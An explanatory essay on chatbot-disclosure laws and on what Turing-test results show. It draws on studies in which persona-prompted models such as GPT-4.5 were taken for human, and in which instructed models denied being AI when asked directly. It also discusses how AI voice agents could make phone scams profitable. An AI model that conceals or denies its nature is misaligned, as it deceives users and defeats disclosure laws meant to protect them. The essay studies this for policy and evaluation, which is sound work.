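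A survey cannot determine how many users must mistake a chatbot for a person before the law requires disclosure. The 15% accepted in the Novartis case would be a plausible starting point in Maine, where it is enough that a chatbot may mislead. California's "would be misled" could mean that most reasonable people would make the mistake. If the European exception requires an AI to be obvious to nearly everyone, it might not apply even when only 5% of users mistake the AI for a person.

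### Can an AI still be obvious?

Interrogators usually judged GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt to be the human, even though they were looking for a machine, so it is hard to see how a provider could argue that such a system is obviously AI from its conversation alone. These games may even overstate how well users detect AI. The figures from Yan and colleagues' team chats imply that participants, who had no warning about AI, called about half of their AI teammates human.

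Voice agents have been easier to recognize, but even the least convincing system in *Human or Machine?* passed as human 7% of the time. A company with an agent like that might persuade a court that a reasonable person would not be misled, but it would struggle to show that users had almost no doubt they were talking to a machine. A newer voice could also make its argument invalid within months.

The exception can still apply where people know from the setting what they are dealing with. Most of the Commission's examples of obvious AI are of this kind, such as an in-house assistant for trained staff or a character in a single-player game. The player knows that no other person can take part, so the character is obviously AI however fluently it talks. But the Commission also lets providers consider writing style and whether a voice sounds robotic. These factors now count almost entirely against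 the provider, because a human-sounding voice shows that the AI is not obvious, while a robotic one is only weak evidence that everybody noticed.

Many providers also do not control their model's style. A business customer can write a persona prompt in a few minutes, and that prompt can make the model far more convincing as a human. A provider that judged its model to be obviously a machine at release would have judged a different system from the one the public meets. The Commission's advice for AI agents avoids this problem. The Commission advises providers who cannot tell in advance whether an agent will deal with people to build it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person.

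### Notices for everyone

A rule like New York's is much easier to enforce, because an official only has to open the app and look for the notice. Under Maine's rule, an official may need evidence of what reasonable consumers thought, and the company makes the initial judgment about its own product, in which it has an interest. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports on sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as well as skilled staff, but telling customers at the start that it was a bot cut purchases by almost 80%. The customers evidently cared whether they were talking to a bot, and the company stood to lose many sales by telling them.

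Alex Bores, a New York legislator, gives a different reason for reminders. He told Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*) that people who know they are talking to an AI still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this. If he is right, testing only whether users are misled would miss part of the harm. But there is little evidence that reminders work. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. The New York Times reported that he knew it was not a real person, and that a message above every chat said the characters' words were made up.

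The main argument against requiring notices for everyone is that most would tell people what they already know. Someone who has paid for an app advertised as an AI learns nothing from a banner that says so, and people who see the same banner every day stop reading it. The Commission calls this "banner blindness" and recommends fitting notices to the context. A worse risk is that if notices become nearly universal, people may take the absence of one as a sign that they are talking to a person. The criminals who called Del Mastro would not have announced a cloned voice under any of these laws.

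Displaying a sentence at the start of a chat costs almost nothing apart from lost sales, but legislators in California worried about the cost of litigation. In 2025 they considered AB 410, which would have required bots to identify themselves in their first message and answer truthfully when asked. Microsoft supported the bill, but the California Senate Appropriations Committee warned in *Bots* (2025) of "unknown, potentially significant costs" to the courts. The bill passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2, but a Senate committee stopped it from advancing in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bots* (2025). Even AB 410 covered only bots that a reasonable person "could believe" were human, and a rule without that condition would give the parties less to litigate.

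The companion-chatbot law became narrower as it moved through the California Legislature. An early draft, which LegiPlex reproduces, required a notice at the start of every interaction and every three hours. A later version kept both notices but added the reasonable-person condition, as a legislative analysis shows. The final law kept the condition and dropped the repeated notices for adults.

Cautious companies may give notice to everyone anyway. The law firm Verrill (2025) expects many businesses in Maine to do so instead of judging what a reasonable consumer would think. Utah encourages this by protecting a business from enforcement over its disclosures if its AI identifies itself at the start and throughout. The reasonable-person condition then matters mainly to companies that would prefer customers not to know, which also have the most reason to make their chatbots convincing.

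## What can evaluators conclude from human judgments?

AI evaluators count how often people mistake a machine for a human, the same mistake a company profits from when it hides that its chatbot is a machine. These mistakes reveal something about the machine, but researchers disagree about what. Jones and Bergen discuss whether passing a Turing test might show intelligence, humanlikeness, the ability to stand in for a person, or the ability to deceive one.

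### What a pass is evidence of

Turing argued that we call other people intelligent because of what they say and do, so if a machine's conversation is indistinguishable from a person's, we have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

The philosopher Keith Gunderson in 1964, and the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford in 1995, objected that the interrogators are fallible. ELIZA's results partly support this objection, since ELIZA won about as many games as GPT-4o did when GPT-4o had no persona prompt, although GPT-4o is far more capable. Another old objection is that the test rewards imitation, regardless of how the machine produces it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. Nobody could build it, but it would pass by looking up its answers, which few people would call thinking.

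Jones and Bergen's results give a more practical reason for doubt. The persona prompt did not make GPT-4.5 more intelligent, but it raised the model's win rate from 36% to 73% by getting it to show less of what it could do. The prompt, which Hager and colleagues reproduce, told the model to be a 19-year-old who leaves out full stops and apostrophes, usually answers in fewer than five words, and neither has wide knowledge nor pretends to.

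Passing still takes some competence, because a model has to follow these instructions and keep track of the conversation, which ELIZA cannot do. Jones and Bergen recommend treating a pass as one of several pieces of evidence about intelligence. Unlike most AI benchmarks, the test lets an interrogator ask anything and follow up on a weak answer, so a model cannot pass by memorizing published questions.

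Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they judged real people to be, even though a model cannot be more human than a person. Jones and Bergen, who lean towards reading the test as a measure of humanlikeness, explain this by saying that interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of a human. On this explanation, the test measures an impression, so a model's score can change when people's ideas about AI change, even if the model stays the same.

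GPT-4.5's 73% win rate could also be called a failure, since an indistinguishable machine would win half its games. Jones and Bergen reply that some people also come across as more human than others, so a machine might resemble the more convincing ones. Evaluators could test this by having some interrogators unknowingly choose between two real people. If certain people regularly won 73% of those games, GPT-4.5's score would be within the human range.

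Jones and Bergen also argue, unconvincingly, that the model did not win through superficial tricks of style. They say that the model must seem more human than half of the people it plays against to pass, and that tricks alone could not achieve this. But interrogators cited linguistic style more often than anything else, so a model with the right slang can beat a person who writes formally. Very short answers also give an interrogator less to judge.

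A pass is better evidence that a model can stand in for a person, but only if the job requires nothing more than being taken for human. Jones and Bergen suggest that such systems could undetectably take over parts of jobs that involve brief conversations. But their games gave the hidden partners no work to do, and a help-desk agent who knew little and gave five-word answers would serve customers poorly. Evaluators can measure substitution more directly by comparing results, as Luo and colleagues did when they counted the sales made by a chatbot and by human staff.

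Deception is the ability these judgments come closest to measuring, because a winning model has led someone to choose it as the human. Jones told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models". But an interrogator in a three-party test must choose somebody, so a wrong choice may be a guess rather than a false belief, which is a good reason to record confidence as well. The researchers also told the model to lie, so its success is evidence that it can deceive when instructed, but not that it would do so unprompted.

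### Failing to find a difference

Most scientific tests succeed by finding a difference, but a machine passes the Turing test when interrogators fail to find one. Hayes and Ford pointed out the problem with this in 1995. Any machine will pass if bored interrogators choose at random, or if the study has too few games to reveal a difference.

Under Jones and Bergen's criterion, a model passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. GPT-4.5 without the persona prompt won 32 of its 76 games against online workers, or 42%. With so few games, that could have been bad luck, so the model counted as indistinguishable from people in that group. If it had won 42% of 200 games, the result would have been significantly below 50% and the model would have failed. A smaller study therefore makes it easier for a model to pass, and evaluators should not be able to get a pass that way.

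One remedy is to decide in advance how large a difference must be to matter. Suppose an evaluator treats any true win rate above 45% as equivalent to a person's. A model that won exactly half of its games would need to play about 270 of them before the evaluator could rule out a true rate below 45%. LLaMa with the persona prompt won 49 of 108 games against students, so its true rate in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 55%. This problem does not arise with GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, because interrogators chose it significantly more often than the real person.

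A control such as ELIZA helps show whether interrogators are guessing at random, and they usually identified it as a machine. But recognizing a program from the 1960s doesn't show that they could notice subtler differences. A modern model that people still recognize is a more demanding control. GPT-4o without a persona prompt was such a control in the five-minute games, and it won only 21% of the time. The 15-minute games used only ELIZA as a control, so they provide weaker evidence that interrogators could notice subtle differences.

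### Prompts, interrogators and dates

The claim that "GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test" is about a model together with a prompt. Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt doesn't undermine the result, since every AI system needs some instructions and a developer could train the same behavior into the model. This is right if the question is what the model can do. Bergen concluded more narrowly that GPT-4.5 and the other models could seem human but were less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

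Evaluators should choose a prompt that suits their question. An evaluator who wants to know what a fraudster could achieve should search hard for the most convincing prompt, while one interested in ordinary chatbots should use a prompt without a persona. Jones and Bergen tested their chosen prompt in new games, so a lucky score in the early trials could not inflate the published one. Their figure is still a minimum for what a fraudster could achieve, because they tried only five prompts and a fraudster might try many more.

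The choice of interrogators can also decide whether a model passes. GPT-4.5 without the persona prompt passed with online workers but failed with students. The students may have been better interrogators, or their fellow students may have been easier to recognize as human. We cannot tell from these games which explanation is right, because each group supplied its own hidden human partners. Researchers could find out by having each group question the other.

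Experience with AI made no consistent difference in Jones and Bergen's games, but it mattered in the spoken conversations of *Human or Machine?*. Listeners who described themselves as most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. The findings may differ because Jones and Bergen's games used text. Whether a new test uses text or speech, it should record its interrogators' experience, because a sample of enthusiasts might detect a system that would fool most of its users.

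Results also go out of date. By the time Jones and Bergen's journal article appeared, 14 months after the preprint, GPT-4.5 was no longer available. The voice test has also aged. One weakness of its nine systems was their unnaturally regular rhythm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company's July 2026 voice models listen while they speak and can follow pauses and interruptions. These models may be much harder to recognize, but the earlier test cannot show whether they are.

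### Software in place of interrogators

Evaluators could keep up with new models more easily if software did the judging. In 1996, Stuart Watt proposed an "inverted" Turing test, in which a machine is the judge and passes if it tells people from machines as well as people do. Hager and colleagues built Inverse Turing Bench on this idea, using paired transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games and leaving out very short ones.

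The original human interrogators were right in 55% of the pairs. GPTZero, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better, with GPT-5.5 right in 76%. Many other models did no better than the interrogators. GPT-4 was right in 48%, about the same as guessing, and the older GPT-3.5 in only 40%. The best judges were newer than the models they judged, and Hager and colleagues note that they may have seen those models' writing in training. Their scores might fall if they judged models of their own generation.

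Whether such software can replace interrogators depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The most accurate judge is best for finding out whether a machine leaves any detectable trace, but a judge that outperforms people gives the wrong answer about whether people would be fooled. In the games with the persona prompt, interrogators did worse than chance, so the machines passed. Claude was right in 59% of the same games, significantly better than chance, so the machines would have failed with Claude as the interrogator.

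A model standing in for human interrogators would have to make the same mistakes as people in the same games, not just match their overall accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini came within a percentage point of human accuracy, at 55%, but it could have misjudged entirely different conversations.

Software makes its own kinds of mistakes. Claude and GPT-5.5 recognized ELIZA every time, but GPTZero was right in only 59% of ELIZA's games, because it looks for statistical patterns typical of language models and ELIZA isn't one. An evaluator who used ELIZA as the only control would wrongly conclude that GPTZero could hardly detect machines. GPTZero's accuracy also fell to 77% when it classified one dialogue at a time instead of comparing two, and that figure is more relevant to someone with a single suspicious chat.

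These judges also depend on people because they read conversations in which a human interrogator was trying to expose the machine, and such conversations probably contain more clues than ordinary ones. Replacing the interrogator completely would require software that also asks the questions. The Turing Hotel, in which AI and human participants all talk and judge, is an early attempt at this.

General-purpose software has done worse than people at judging voices. *Human or Machine?* tested nine models as judges, and they averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for people. The human score was only slightly better than the 67% a judge would have earned by always answering "machine", since two-thirds of the test dialogues contained a synthetic voice. OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to answer "human". It recognized 96% of the human dialogues but caught only 27% of the conversational AI systems and almost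 none of the dialogues made with text-to-speech software.

The researchers then trained their own judge, which rates a dialogue on 18 features, such as rhythm and emotional expression, before giving a verdict. It was right 96% of the time and identified 93% of the text-to-speech dialogues, though it had not been trained on any. The researchers offer its ratings as a guide to making voices more humanlike, since they show developers which features reveal that a speaker is a machine. Hager and colleagues, by contrast, did not publish their detailed analysis of the judges' errors, partly because developers could tune their models to it.

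### How developers and institutes assess the risk

Government institutes and AI companies have reason to care whether people mistake a machine for a person, since impersonation and phone fraud depend on it. But their recent studies mostly measure the machine's statements about itself or what its listeners would do, rather than whether listeners think it is human.

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, argues that people can no longer rely on noticing a machine, and cites Jones and Bergen's result as one reason. It proposes that models should always admit to being AI when a user asks directly. To test whether models do, the researchers put 20 versions of the question to six text models under 35 sets of instructions, repeating each combination ten times.

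Most of the models disclosed that they were AI nearly every time when they were instructed only to be helpful. When they were given a simple role, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most of them. When they were instructed not to say they were AI, every text model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding a requirement to be honest raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%. The study used single questions in English, so it doesn't show what happens when a user keeps asking.

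A model that always answered honestly would fail a Turing test whenever an interrogator asked whether it was a machine, as interrogators did in 19% of Jones and Bergen's games. Its failure would be evidence of good training, but not much evidence of how humanlike it could be. Evaluators should therefore count games that a model lost by admitting it was a machine separately from those in which the interrogator worked it out. *Human or Machine?* removed dialogues with such admissions before the judging, which is reasonable for measuring how human a voice sounds but hides how often the systems were honest.

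Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) studied fraud more directly in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. The team, which included researchers at Meta, gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls and asked whether they would comply. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might, rising to 36% for a call from a supposed relative in distress. Voices from one company, Sesame, received ratings close to those of human callers.

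Participants also judged whether the caller was human, and the results show why evaluators need both error rates. Participants recognized about 70% of the AI voices but only 24% to 46% of the real human voices, so they called more than half of the real people AI. At those rates, the answer "AI" has a likelihood ratio between about 0.9 and 1.3, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. Hearing a scam may have made participants suspicious of every caller.

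The human-or-machine judgment also mattered less for fraud than one might expect. In this study, the caller's persuasiveness best predicted compliance, although Bhatti and colleagues describe perceived authenticity as central to phone scams. Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger is the low cost of AI calls. They estimate that scam calls lose money when the callers earn American wages, but that several AI models could make them profitable. A machine that many people recognize could still be profitable if it makes enough calls. The compliance figures are only rough, because people heard a recording and imagined what they would do, and "might" counted as compliance.

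Before releasing its July 2026 voice models, OpenAI had internal and external expert testers probe them for impersonation, scams and manipulation, with the surrounding safeguards switched off. OpenAI reports that the models already followed its policies on voice cloning and impersonation and that later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes for other problems. This kind of testing can reveal whether a model will imitate a particular person on request, but not whether listeners would take its ordinary voice for a person's. The system card contains no listening test of that, and a provider that wanted to rely on the European exception for obvious AI would need such a test.

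### What a report of a test should contain

Evaluators would prevent much of the confusion about these results if they reported the same few facts each time. The table lists these facts and gives them for Jones and Bergen's study.

| What to report | Does Jones and Bergen's study meet it? |
|---|---|
| Both error rates, with the number of games | Yes. In a three-party game, choosing the AI means mistaking a machine for a human and a human for a machine at once, so the win rate gives both |
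| A control that interrogators should catch, and its score | Yes. ELIZA in all the studies, and GPT-4o in the five-minute games |
| The full prompt, and how many prompts the researchers tried | Yes. They published every prompt and tried five |
| The interrogators' experience with AI | Yes. An exit survey asked about their knowledge of language models and use of chatbots |
| The interrogators' incentive | Yes. Course credit or payment, with no reward for a correct verdict |
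| Length, in minutes and messages | Yes. Typically eight messages in up to five minutes, and 22 in 15 minutes |
| The exact model version | Partly. They name each model, but the label for GPT-5 was "gpt-5-chat-latest" |
| The date of the games | Partly. Readers can infer it for the five-minute games |

The label "gpt-5-chat-latest" refers to whatever version OpenAI was supplying under that name at the time, and OpenAI can change it. A dated version number would let someone else repeat the test, at least until the company withdrew the model. The news in the prompt for the online workers ends on March 12, 2025, so those games took place around the middle of that month. A reader in December 2026 should be able to tell immediately that the most convincing system in the study is more than a year and a half old.

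The study does well because it was careful and because a three-party test makes the error rates simple. But a person who answers the phone or opens a chat faces one partner, who may well be human, and a court or a regulator cannot learn from a win rate how often people in that position mistake a real person for a machine. Evaluators who expect others to rely on their figures could run some two-party games with the same models, prompts and interrogators, and publish how often the interrogators called the humans machines.
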